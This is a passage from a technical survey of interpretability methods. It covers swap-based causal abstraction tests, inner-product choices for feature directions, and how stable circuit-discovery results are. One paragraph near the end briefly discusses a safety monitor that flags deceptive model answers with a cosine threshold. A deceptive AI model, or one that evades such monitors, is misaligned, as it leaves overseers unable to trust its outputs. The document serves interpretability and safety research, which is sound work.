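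Their main task was hierarchical equality, which is the four-bit task with a vector of four numbers in place of each bit. The network had three hidden layers of 16 neurons and solved the task almost perfectly. With linear maps, the IIA of the algorithm that makes both comparisons fell substantially in the third layer, but with the RevNet it was nearly perfect in all three layers. A researcher who used only linear maps would naturally conclude that the comparisons are easier to find in the earlier layers.

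They also tried untrained networks with random weights. The most powerful maps still reached an IIA of over 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing. As training went on, simpler maps gradually caught up.

Another experiment is more troubling because the right algorithm was known in advance. The task was to compute "(P and Q) or (Q and R)", where P, Q and R each say whether two vectors are equal. The formula "Q and (P or R)" always gives the same answer but has different intermediate steps. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to use the first formula in its second layer and another to use the second formula in that layer. With linear maps, the right formula was identifiable in both networks, since IIA was perfect for the formula the network had learned and about 75% or 65% for the other. With the RevNet, both formulas scored almost perfectly on both networks.

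For language models, they used indirect object identification. A prompt such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task.

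The RevNet nevertheless aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size. It also aligned the algorithm, though less accurately, with the two small trained models that fail the task. The largest model began to learn the task only around step 3,000, but an eight-layer RevNet had nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training started. The IIA of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's performance and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

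A model can pass the test for a task it can't do because IIA, in this experiment, counts only trials with a swap. In those trials, the inverse of φ determines what the later layers receive, so a powerful map can do the part of the task that the model never learned. Without a swap, φ and its inverse cancel out and the model gives its usual answer. The theorem doesn't cover models that can't do the task, since they violate its fifth assumption.

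### Rocks, walls and programs

Philosophers had already debated a similar question, which is what makes a physical object run a program. On a simple theory, an object runs a program if we can map its physical states to the program's states so that the program's states occur in the right order. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that this theory makes it trivial to claim that an object runs a program. Suppose a rock warming in the sun passes through four states, r₁ to r₄, and a program alternates between states A and B. If we map r₁ and r₃ to A, and r₂ and r₄ to B, the rock counts as running the program. If we group its states differently, it counts as running other programs. Searle made a similar point about the wall behind him.

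David Chalmers (1996) replied with a stricter theory. The program's state must have several components, each corresponding to a part of the object, and the causal relations among the parts must mirror those in the program. These relations must also hold for states the object never entered. The rock fails because the mapping covers only four moments of its history and treats its whole state as a single item.

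| Requirement | The rock | A network under the theorem's map |
|---|---|---|
| States occur in the right order (the simple theory) | met | met |
| The match also holds for what did not happen (Chalmers) | not met | met, for all inputs and swaps |
| Each component has its own part (Chalmers) | not met | met if a translated coordinate counts as a part |

Geiger and colleagues therefore regard the theorem as a stronger triviality argument than the old ones, and think it plausibly defeats all earlier causal accounts of implementation, including Chalmers's. It is weaker in another respect, because it applies only to networks that already solve the task and so doesn't apply to a rock.

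A defender of Chalmers could avoid the theorem by insisting that the parts be neurons or groups of neurons, not coordinates that a researcher has constructed. But this requirement is too strict, because it also excludes rotations, and without them Geiger's team could not find the two comparisons even in a network that seemed to make them. It is more useful to ask which changes of coordinates to allow.

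### Existence, learning and new inputs

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples or that a learned map will work on new inputs. In the experiments, learning clearly failed for one proposed algorithm for hierarchical equality, which stores an exact copy of the first vector. Its IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map. When Sutter and colleagues trained the RevNet on 1,000 examples, it reached over 99% on those examples, but with 1.28 million it could not get above 55% even on the training set. They found no two inputs with the same activations, so the activations probably contained the information, but the RevNet lacked the capacity to use it.

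In the main experiment, the same names could appear in training and test sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested on names that weren't in the training sentences, even complex maps failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter language model. On the trained model, the RevNet still scored perfectly and the linear map scored reasonably well. The difference is good evidence that the trained model contains something relevant to the task that the untrained one lacks.

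It is weaker evidence about which algorithm the trained model uses, because the experiment tested only one algorithm. Success on new inputs also doesn't always distinguish between algorithms. In the experiment with the two logical formulas, the test inputs were fresh random vectors, and the formula that the network had not been trained to use still scored almost perfectly with the RevNet. A test on new inputs is informative only if they differ from the training inputs in a way that would make a memorised solution fail.

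A useful test must be able to fail, and limiting the class of maps makes failure more likely. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports using DAS with rotations to search two versions of a language model for the digit carried in addition. On 64 new pairs of problems, swapping the proposed carry representation produced the predicted answer 1.6% of the time in one version and 12.5% in the other, so the hypothesis did not pass automatically. The models may not store the carry in the proposed form, or 1,024 training pairs may have been too few to find it.

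### Who chooses the admissible maps?

Geiger and colleagues respond to the theorem by defining implementation relative to a class of admissible translations, such as rotations. A network implements an algorithm relative to a class if some translation in that class makes the algorithm an abstraction of the network. If the class includes every translation, then every suitable network implements every algorithm for its task. They are willing to accept this result because even a contrived translation gives control over the network, by specifying how to change its activations to get any result that the algorithm predicts. But they deny that every true claim of implementation is a good explanation.

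They illustrate the difference with a circuit for the four-bit task. One of its inner variables, d₁, records whether a matches b, but nothing else in the circuit uses it. The other, d₂, computes the final answer directly from all four bits, and the output copies it. We can recode the two as B₁ and B₂, where B₁ equals d₁, and B₂ is 1 if d₁ and d₂ are equal. B₂ then always records whether c matches d. The recoding is reversible, and with it the circuit passes every swap for the algorithm that compares a with b, compares c with d, and then compares the results. Changing B₁ while holding B₂ fixed also changes d₂, which controls the output.

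Most people would say that this circuit doesn't carry out that algorithm, since it doesn't use its comparison of a with b. Restricting the mapping to rotations leads to the same conclusion, because no rotation of d₁ and d₂ lets the circuit pass those swap tests.

Geiger and colleagues prefer some translations to others because those translations help with prediction. They see little reason to ask for more than the contrived map if we only want to account for one fixed set of inputs and outputs. But we usually want to know what a system will do in new situations or after more training. Suppose a child can judge whether two shapes are related to each other in the same way as two faces. If she does this by comparing the items within each pair and then comparing the results, she should also manage with arrows, provided she can tell up from down. A table of her answers for shapes and faces gives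 no reason to expect this. Geiger and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who found that variables located with linear maps help to predict how language models handle variants of a task, such as a price comparison in an unfamiliar currency.

Does the network determine the right class of maps, or does the interpreter choose it? There is some reason to think networks favour linear maps. Later parts of a network can easily read linearly stored information, and in the Pythia experiments the linear maps tracked the model's real progress much more closely than the RevNet did. Geiger and colleagues knew of no case in which a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable non-linearly.

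Small recurrent networks store some sequences non-linearly, so a rule that allows only linear maps would miss real structure in them. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that linear maps are preferable but say they can't justify it formally. Their linear maps sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even linear maps can learn part of the task. Researchers had a similar dispute about probes, which are classifiers trained to read information from activations, and didn't agree on a rule for how complex a probe may be. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) lists safeguards that make contrived maps harder to construct, such as intervening on several variables at once, but acknowledges that the safeguards don't rule such maps out.

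Both seem to contribute. The interpreter decides which new situations matter and how accurate the predictions must be, and Geiger and colleagues expect the appropriate restrictions to vary with the system and the task. Once she has decided, she can't choose whether a given map succeeds. If it works for one set of names and fails for another, that is a result about the network and the map. In situations she can't test, which are often the ones that matter most for safety, she has to rely on her assumptions about which maps are natural.

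### Dormant pathways

Rotations can also produce misleading results. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that swapping activations along a learned direction can change a network's behaviour through a pathway the network doesn't normally use, which they called an interpretability illusion.

For example, take two directions in a network's activations, with coordinates x and y. Let x be 1 or −1 depending on some property of the input, and suppose nothing later in the network uses it. Let y be 0 on all ordinary inputs, although the output would change if y were 1. Copying x from a source input into a base input doesn't affect the output, and copying y only replaces 0 with 0. But if the base is at (−1, 0) and the source is at (1, 0), copying the component along the diagonal between the two directions moves the base to (0, 1). Since y is now 1, the output changes. The diagonal therefore appears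 to carry the property and control the output, although neither x nor y does both on ordinary inputs.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024, and Geiger was an author of both papers. According to Sutter and colleagues, Wu and colleagues argued that these illusions may result from particular ways of evaluating an intervention, and that what counts as an illusion depends on how one defines causality. Wu and colleagues also denied that using directions the network normally ignores makes an intervention inherently flawed.

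The two sides are partly answering different questions. The diagonal can be used to change the network's output, but it would mislead someone who wants to know how the network reached an output on an ordinary input, because y was 0 throughout and x had no effect. Claims about what a model wants are usually about how it reaches its outputs, so the objection by Makelov and colleagues has more force for those claims.

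*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that doesn't need a dormant direction. Its example is a language model that correctly chooses "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. Adding a neuron that records whether the subject is male or female, but has no outgoing connections, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. But swapping values between a sentence about a man and one about a woman, along a direction at 45 degrees to both this neuron and the one that controls the verb, can change "is" to "are". The swap test then supports the false conclusion that the model chooses the verb by gender.

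Nobody has to add a neuron to a real model, because it already contains many directions that distinguish inputs in ways the model may not use for the task at hand. The researchers report finding such features in tests of grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. In the constructed example, a researcher could expose the mistake by changing only the gender neuron and seeing that the verb stays the same. In a trained model, she would first have to decide which directions to treat as separate, which depends on her choice of coordinates.

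## Which basis and inner product define a feature direction

A researcher needs an inner product to say that two feature directions are nearly perpendicular, or that one is longer than the other. An inner product is a rule that turns two vectors into a number, and it defines lengths and angles. Most researchers use the Euclidean inner product, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results, but a network's predictions often give no reason to prefer it.

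### Same predictions, different angles

A language model's last step is a simple calculation. The final layer has an activation h, each token in the vocabulary has an output vector u, and the token's score is hᵀu, the sum of the products of their coordinates. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If A is any invertible matrix, we can replace h with Ah and every u with A⁻ᵀu, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose of A. Then

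(Ah)ᵀ(A⁻ᵀu) = hᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀu = hᵀu,

so every prediction stays the same. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that the training objective depends on these vectors only through the probabilities, so it can't favour one version over another.

The change does affect angles. Let A subtract the second coordinate from the first, so that A = [[1, −1], [0, 1]].

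| | Original coordinates | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| First direction | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Second direction | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Output vector of one token | (2, 1) | (2, 3) |
| Token's score at each direction | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
| Cosine between the directions | 0.71 | 0 |

We could also keep the original coordinates and change the inner product to ⟨v, w⟩ = vᵀMw, with M = AᵀA = [[1, −1], [−1, 2]]. Multiplying M by (1, 1) gives (0, 1), and the dot product of that with (1, 0) is 0, so the two directions are again perpendicular. If two directions don't lie on the same line, we can choose A to put them at any angle between 0° and 180°.

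The choice also affects swap tests. Distributed alignment search, for example, uses a rotation to swap activations along a direction, replacing the component along that direction and keeping the perpendicular part. Allowing only rotations already assumes an inner product, which determines what counts as perpendicular. Suppose the base activation is (0, 0), the source is (1, 1) and the swap is along (1, 0). In the original coordinates, the result is (1, 0) and the token's score rises from 0 to 2. In the new coordinates, the source is (0, 1), which has no component along (1, 0), so the swap changes nothing and the score stays at 0.

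### What the architecture fixes

A network's design limits how we can change coordinates inside it without changing what it computes. In a perceptron block, a non-linear function such as ReLU acts on each neuron separately. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). So rotating the activations before ReLU and undoing the rotation afterwards can change the result. We can still reorder the neurons, or multiply one by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. Such a layer has a privileged basis, meaning that its design singles out the neurons as coordinates. This doesn't guarantee that each neuron stands for one feature, and many don't.

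No such function acts on the separate coordinates of the residual stream. Attention heads and perceptron blocks read from it and write to it through weight matrices, so we can rotate the whole stream and adjust those matrices to compensate. Most transformers also normalise the stream before each read, usually by dividing it by its length. Rotations preserve length but uneven stretching doesn't, so the permitted changes are mostly rotations. Even the choice of rotation is not entirely arbitrary, because some kinds of normalisation subtract the average coordinate, which singles out one direction, and common training algorithms adapt the step size for each weight separately, which can favour particular coordinates in practice.

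There is therefore some reason to use Euclidean angles in the residual stream, because rotating it preserves them. But rotation also preserves the angles given by other inner products, such as one computed from the covariance of the activations. In the final layer, many models also multiply each normalised coordinate by a learned weight before comparing the activation with the output vectors. If we double one of these weights and halve the matching coordinate of every output vector, the scores stay the same but the Euclidean angles change.

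Attention heads allow even more freedom in the choice of basis. A head determines how strongly one token draws on another by taking the dot product of a query vector from the first and a key vector from the second. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) explain in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that any invertible linear change to the queries leaves this product the same if the keys undergo a compensating change. Many models encode a token's position by rotating pairs of coordinates in these vectors. In those models, each pair can only be rotated and scaled separately, but this can still alter the angles between vectors.

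This affects KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity. KeyDiff can discard different tokens under two sets of weights that compute exactly the same function. Yao and colleagues object to explaining KeyDiff's success by the geometry of the keys, though they don't dispute that the method works. They suggest measuring the distance between two keys by how much the attention scores change, on average, when one key replaces the other. This distance is the same for both sets of weights.

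### What identical predictions fix

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) prove in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that, under certain conditions, if two models make the same predictions, their final-layer activations can differ only by an invertible linear map.

Let f(x) and f′(x) be the two models' final activations for an input x, each with M dimensions, and let g(y) and g′(y) be their output vectors for a token y. If the models always give the same probabilities, they also give the same ratio of probabilities for any two tokens a and b. Taking the logarithm of that ratio removes the softmax denominator and leaves

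(g′(a) − g′(b))ᵀ f′(x) = (g(a) − g(b))ᵀ f(x).

Each pair of tokens gives one equation of this kind. We choose M pairs and put the differences for the two models into the columns of two matrices, L′ and L. If both matrices are invertible, then

L′ᵀ f′(x) = Lᵀ f(x), so f′(x) = (L L′⁻¹)ᵀ f(x).

The matrix on the right doesn't depend on x, so a single linear map relates the two models on every input.

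The proof needs at least M + 1 different outputs to make L and L′ invertible. Meta's 7-billion-parameter language model LLaMA-2 has enough, with 32,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions. An image classifier with 10 classes and 512 dimensions has too few, because its output vectors have at most nine independent differences and its predictions give no information about the other 503 dimensions.

The predictions must also match exactly. If one model gives a rare word a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion, their overall predictions barely differ, but the logarithms in the proof differ a lot. Two models that predict almost equally well can therefore have quite different activations.

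The theorem covers only the final layer. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on about 2,000 sentences. They found that the models' final layers were closer to being linear transformations of one another than the three earlier layers they examined. One would expect this from the theorem, although the four models make different predictions and so don't strictly meet its conditions.

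Where the theorem applies, it gives some reason to take linear structure seriously. If a linear classifier can read a property from one model's final layer, another linear classifier can read it from the final layer of any model with the same predictions. The theorem doesn't rule out non-linear alignment maps, because it is about how two models relate to each other, not how a model relates to an algorithm. It also gives no reason to trust angles, since the linear map between the two models may change them.

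### Choosing an inner product

Park and colleagues propose an inner product based on meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary without the other. Language and gender are an example, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations of English or French and male or female. They define a causal inner product as one that makes the directions for any two causally separable concepts perpendicular.

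They find the direction for a concept by averaging the differences between the output vectors of word pairs, such as "queen" minus "king". For two such directions v and w, they use

⟨v, w⟩ = vᵀ Cov(u)⁻¹ w,

where Cov(u) is the covariance matrix of the output vectors, with every token in the vocabulary counted equally. This has the effect of shrinking the directions in which output vectors vary most, a procedure known as whitening. It also solves the problem of the two columns in the table above. If we multiply all the output vectors by some matrix, the covariance changes in a way that exactly cancels the effect, so every version of the model gives the same angles.

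The formula assumes that if we measure how strongly a random token's output vector expresses each of two causally separable concepts, the two measurements are independent (the proof only needs them to be uncorrelated). For example, learning that a word is French should tell us almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Park and colleagues make this assumption for words drawn with equal probability from the vocabulary. It could fail for words drawn from ordinary text, where French passages might happen to be mostly about men. Weighting words by how often they occur in text would give a different inner product, which would also be unaffected by changes of coordinates.

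Even with the assumption, making separable concepts perpendicular doesn't determine a unique inner product. For LLaMA-2, it leaves 4,096 numbers to choose. Park and colleagues set them all to 1 and say they have no principle for choosing particular values.

They tested the method on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2. The directions for most separable concepts were nearly perpendicular, while those for related concepts, such as verb forms, were not. To their surprise, the Euclidean inner product also worked fairly well, though it gave the direction from common to uncommon words a high cosine similarity with many unrelated concepts. In Gemma-2B, a smaller model, the Euclidean inner product didn't reflect the concepts' meanings, but the causal one still did.

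One worry is that almost any two vectors are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. The cosine between two random vectors in n dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√n, or about 0.016 for LLaMA-2. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argue that whitening makes this worse because it makes the output vectors as close to perpendicular as it can. They mainly criticised *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, in which Park's group extended the method to categories such as mammals and animals. Golechha and colleagues ran that paper's code on five nonsense categories, one containing "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", and found the same near-perpendicular pattern. They found it again when they replaced the trained output vectors with random ones. Words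 for joy were also almost perpendicular to the direction for sadness, although one would expect them to point the opposite way.

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, conclude that this objection weakened the evidence from perpendicular directions. The groups of related concepts are not decisive evidence either. Even if all output vectors were equally long and perpendicular to one another, so that their geometry carried no meaning, the differences "accepts" minus "accept" and "accepted" minus "accept" would have a cosine of 0.5, because both subtract the vector for "accept".

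Other results from Park and colleagues are harder to explain by chance. For 26 of the 27 concepts, word pairs they had left out when computing the direction still lined up with it much better than random pairs did. When they gave the model the text "Long live the" and pushed its activation towards "female", "queen" became the most likely next word and "king" eventually dropped out of the top five. So there is good evidence that these directions are related to the concepts, but much less evidence that the angles between them are.

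### An inner product for sparse dictionaries

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, choose an inner product for a different purpose. They want to know when a sparse dictionary gives only one way to break an activation into parts. They treat each activation as a combination of at most K directions from the dictionary, and define the atomic inner product of two directions as

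⟨dᵢ, dⱼ⟩ = dᵢᵀ S dⱼ,

where the matrix S comes from the model's own activations. Let μ be the largest absolute value of this product for any two different directions in the dictionary. The decomposition is unique if

μ < 1/(2K − 1).

To prove this, assume every direction has length 1. If two different combinations of K directions gave the same activation, their difference would be a combination of at most 2K directions that equals zero. Let c be its largest coefficient in absolute value, and take the inner product of the difference with the direction that c multiplies. That direction's own term contributes c, and the others contribute at most (2K − 1)μ|c| in absolute value, which is less than |c|. The inner product therefore can't be zero, so the difference can't be zero either.

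This condition is hard to meet because, with K = 50, μ must be below 0.0101, which is less than the typical Euclidean cosine between random vectors in LLaMA-2. Hu and colleagues therefore use a softer score called stability. They replace the maximum overlap and the maximum number of active directions with quantiles, and the score is the highest quantile at which the condition still holds. They also measure fidelity, or how well the dictionary reconstructs the activations. Neurons had high fidelity but low stability, while published dictionaries were generally more stable but lost information. A new type of sparse autoencoder scored above 98% for stability in all eight combinations of model and dataset, with fidelity between 85.5% and 97.3%.

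A decomposition can be unique even when the dictionary fails the test. If a dictionary contains only (1, 0) and (1, 1), every vector in the plane has exactly one decomposition, because neither direction is a multiple of the other. With K = 2 the limit is 1/3, so this dictionary fails under the Euclidean inner product, where the cosine is 0.71, and passes under the matrix M from earlier, where the cosine is 0. The test result depends on the inner product, but uniqueness doesn't. The condition also takes the dictionary as given, so passing the test doesn't rule out another dictionary that works equally well.

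### Claims that need a metric

Yao and colleagues argue that researchers should state which changes of coordinates a claim is supposed to survive, where in the network they took the activations, and what they computed from them and how. The claim should then be true in all of the permitted coordinates or in none. A claim about the model's function must survive at least the changes that the architecture allows without altering that function. Yao and colleagues don't propose another inner product.

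The table sorts some common claims in this way. In each case, the researcher recomputes the quantity after changing the coordinates.

| Claim | Any invertible linear map | Rotation and uniform rescaling | Rotation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A linear classifier can read the property | holds | holds | holds |
| Adding the full difference of means has a given effect | holds | holds | holds |
| A set of directions spans k dimensions | holds | holds | holds |
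| Two directions have a given Euclidean cosine | can fail | holds | holds |
| One direction has more variance than another | can fail | holds | holds |
| A vector has a given length | can fail | can fail | holds |
| A dictionary has a given reconstruction error | can fail | can fail | holds |

The difference of means is the average activation on one set of inputs minus the average on another. If every activation h becomes Ah, the difference v becomes Av. Adding it to an activation gives Ah + Av = A(h + v), which is the old result in new coordinates, so the output is the same. This no longer holds if a researcher first rescales the vector to length 1, as many do, because length depends on the inner product.

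A linear classifier multiplies the activation by a vector of weights w. It gives the same readings in the new coordinates if w becomes A⁻ᵀw, which is a different rule from the one for v. With the matrix A from the two-dimensional example, (1, 1) becomes (0, 1) if it is a difference of means and (1, 2) if it is a set of classifier weights. Researchers often compare the two kinds of vector, or add a classifier's weights to the activations to steer a model. Both practices need an inner product to convert between the two kinds.

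A single method can include both steps that depend on the choice of inner product and steps that don't. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, train a dictionary with a penalty on products between the vector that detects one feature and the vector that writes another. These products stay the same under any invertible linear change of coordinates. The training also minimises Euclidean reconstruction error, which can change under such a map.

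Researchers who avoid inner products still have to choose which features to look for. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment by Nanda and colleagues with a small transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear classifiers applied to its activations could tell black stones from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy. Accuracy reached 99% when the classifiers instead had to tell whether each stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Someone who had tested only for colour might have concluded that the network didn't represent the board linearly.

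One could object that a company deploys one particular set of weights, not every equivalent rewriting of it, so the angles in that model are facts about it. Yao and colleagues accept this but reply that such facts belong to one training run until someone shows that they recur in others. One run may be enough for a safety monitor that watches a single model. If a cosine threshold reliably catches deceptive answers on that model, it doesn't matter that an equivalent model would need a different threshold. Such differences matter much more if a researcher infers from nearly opposite directions for honesty and deception that the model treats them as opposites, since joy and sadness were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product.

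## Circuit discovery in language models under different analytic choices

Méloux and colleagues tested every circuit in a network that computes XOR, but a language model has too many circuits for anyone to do the same. *Explanation Multiplicity* counts 32,491 connections between the components of GPT-2 small, and the number of possible subsets of these connections has almost 10,000 digits. Researchers therefore use search algorithms, which usually return a single circuit. The same algorithm can return a very different circuit when its settings change.

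### From the whole model to a circuit

In most circuit research on transformers, the nodes are attention heads and perceptron blocks, and an edge runs from each node to every later node that reads its output from the residual stream. The researcher chooses a task and pairs each ordinary ("clean") prompt with a corrupted one that lacks the information needed to solve it. For indirect object identification, a clean prompt might be "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", which should continue with "Mary". The corrupted prompt has three different names, so it has no right answer. She then

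1. scores each edge by how much the output changes if the edge carries its value from the corrupted prompt,
2. keeps the edges with the highest scores and replaces the values on all the others,
3. measures how much of the model's original behaviour is left.

The search algorithms differ mainly in how they score edges. ACDC (automated circuit discovery) works backwards from the output and tests one edge at a time. If replacing an edge's value changes the output probabilities by less than a threshold, ACDC deletes the edge before testing the next, so early deletions can affect later ones. Edge attribution patching is faster because it only estimates the effects. It multiplies the difference between an edge's corrupted and clean values by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that value. Other methods use gradient descent to learn which edges to keep.

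The last step measures the circuit's faithfulness, or how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour. One common measure is how much of the full model's gap between the scores of the right and wrong names the circuit recovers. If the full model scores "Mary" 5 points above "John" and the circuit alone scores it 4 points above, the circuit recovers 80% of the gap.

### What replaces the removed parts

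*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices researchers make when they remove part of a model.

| Choice | Some of the options |
|---|---|
| Size of the parts | heads and perceptron blocks, neurons, dictionary features |
| What to replace | a part's whole output, one edge, a whole path from input to output |
| Replacement value | zero, an average over many prompts, the value from another prompt, noise |
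| Token positions | all positions, or only some |
| Direction | corrupted values in a clean run, or clean values in a corrupted run |
| Where to intervene | on the circuit, or on everything outside it |

The researcher also has to choose the prompts, the measure of faithfulness and the threshold for keeping an edge. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies on six such choices and found that no two matched on all six.

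They then retested the best-known circuit in the field, which Wang and colleagues (2023) had found by hand in GPT-2 small for indirect object identification. Wang's team reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's gap between the two names. With other reasonable methods, the results ranged from below 0%, where the circuit scores the wrong name higher, to above 100%, where it favors the right name by a larger gap than the full model does. The method that best matched Wang's description of the circuit, replacing single edges at specific token positions, gave a median well over 100%.

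Even the averaging method affects the result. Suppose the full model's gap is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's gap is 2 on both. If we average the gaps before dividing, the circuit recovers 2/2.5 = 80%. If we calculate a percentage for each prompt and average those, it recovers (50% + 200%)/2 = 125%. In the real data, a few prompts gave scores in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore average near 100% while doing badly on many individual prompts.

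The replacement value matters for a different reason. It partly determines what the circuit has to do. Setting an activation to zero deletes everything it carries, while replacing it with its average, or with its value from a similar prompt, deletes only what varies between prompts. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer built from a known program, so the right circuit was not in doubt. The program calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One edge carries information about each character's position, which the program needs but which is the same for every input. This edge belongs to the circuit if the researcher replaces values with zeros, but not if she uses values from other inputs, because the position information then survives the replacement.

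The circuits found by replacing activations with zeros and with averages are both right, but they answer different questions. A researcher who wants the circuit for indirect object identification to include whatever makes GPT-2 produce a name at all should use zeros. If she takes it for granted that the model will produce a name and wants to know how it picks one, she should use averages. When Miller and colleagues used the same replacement method to define the right circuit and to search for it, all three algorithms they tested found it perfectly. That is encouraging, but a trained model may have many more alternative routes than the small programs in their test.

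### One model, 15,840 analyses

Ajay Mahale measured the combined effect of such choices in *Explanation Multiplicity*, a preprint from August 2026. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document the systems' general logic. Mahale asked whether two competent analysts who examined the same model with the same software would produce compatible documentation.

Mahale studied indirect object identification in GPT-2 small and varied seven choices in the analysis: how to score edges, what to replace removed values with, how to corrupt the prompts, how to measure faithfulness, what threshold to use, how to word the prompts and which random seed to use. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale registered the analysis plan before the main run. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold. A fixed program then summarised each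 circuit in a short statement, for example that the behaviour depends mainly on early layers and involves many components. The circuits produced nine different statements.

The main result is a flip rate, the share of pairs of analyses that lead to different statements. Suppose three of five analysts attribute a behaviour to early layers and two attribute it to late layers. Of the ten possible pairs, three agree on early layers and one agrees on late layers. The other six pairs disagree, so the flip rate is 60%. In general, if N analyses include n₁ with one statement, n₂ with another and so on, then

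flip rate = 1 − [n₁(n₁ − 1) + n₂(n₂ − 1) + …] / [N(N − 1)],

which in this case is 1 − (6 + 2)/20 = 0.6. The flip rate can be fairly high even when most analysts agree. If eight of ten give one statement and two give another, it is 36%.

Mahale's flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement, from 41.1% of the analyses, was that the behaviour depends mainly on early layers and involves many components. The next most common, from 28.5%, attributed it to a few components in late layers. Of the seven choices, fixing the measure of faithfulness reduced the flip rate the most, but it was still 59.4% among analyses that used the same measure.

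The circuits also differed greatly. Mahale measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either, and the median overlap was 4%. Two circuits of 200 edges each with this overlap share about 15 edges, while two random circuits of that size would share about one.

However, this median is weak evidence about whether the analyses found different mechanisms, because the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. Even if a circuit of 10 edges lies entirely inside one of 10,000, their overlap is only 0.1%. The published counts of circuits at each size imply that 47% of all pairs could not overlap by more than 4%, whichever edges they contained. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) had already argued against comparing circuits by overlap alone.

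In a stricter and more convincing comparison, Mahale used only circuits with the same number of edges and removed size from the statement, leaving only whether early, middle or late layers dominate. The statements still differed in 27.1% of pairs. For random circuits of matching sizes, the figure was 38.2%, so the search algorithms do find something in the model that random selection misses.

The pairs used to calculate the 27.1% flip rate also include many that agree for an uninteresting reason. All 2,692 analyses whose circuits had 5,000 or more edges gave the same statement, probably because circuits that large include parts of almost the whole model. Among smaller circuits of equal size, the full statement differed in 34% to 58% of pairs. The faithfulness thresholds also eliminated over half of the planned analyses. One measure lost almost none of its analyses, while the other three lost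 63% to 78%. The flip rate might be quite different for a more balanced set of analyses, or for another model or task.

### Different edges, same computation

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, by Alireza Bayat Makou and colleagues, supports a more reassuring view. They kept the search method fixed and varied the inputs. The task was to continue a repeated sequence. Given A B C D, some unrelated words and then A B C, the model should produce D. They drew the words from four bands of frequency in the model's training data and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC three times per condition on five Pythia models, with fresh prompts each time, and obtained 75 circuits.

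The circuits differed considerably in structure. In the largest model, two circuits for the same word-frequency band overlapped by 38.5% on average, compared with 36.6% for two circuits from different bands. So nearly all of the variation appeared just from running the search again on new prompts, without any change in word frequency.

Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether the differences mattered. The edges that ACDC had selected in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Edges that it had selected for only one band did nothing on their own. When the researchers added them to the edges common to all five conditions, accuracy on the other bands rose 81% to 97% as much as it did on the band where ACDC had found them. If these edges had been part of a special mechanism for rare words, they should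 have helped much less with common words.

To check that their tests would detect a real difference, they also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token of the prompt. One rule was to copy from earlier in the prompt, and the other was to use a memorised table. In the six models where the rules were shown to rely on different components, each rule's circuit averaged 99.9% accuracy on that rule and 57.7% on the other, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

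This result also depends on analytic choices. Many earlier studies tested a circuit by keeping every outgoing edge of each of its components, including edges the algorithm had rejected. In the largest Pythia model, this method raised the accuracy of the edges common to all conditions by 85 percentage points. When Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced values with zeros instead of values from corrupted prompts, the circuits in the three largest models did little better than chance.

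### Do the two studies conflict?

Mahale considered the possibility that the circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* were also interchangeable, and rejected it. The argument rests on Cohen's kappa, a measure of how much more often two circuits agree than one would expect by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

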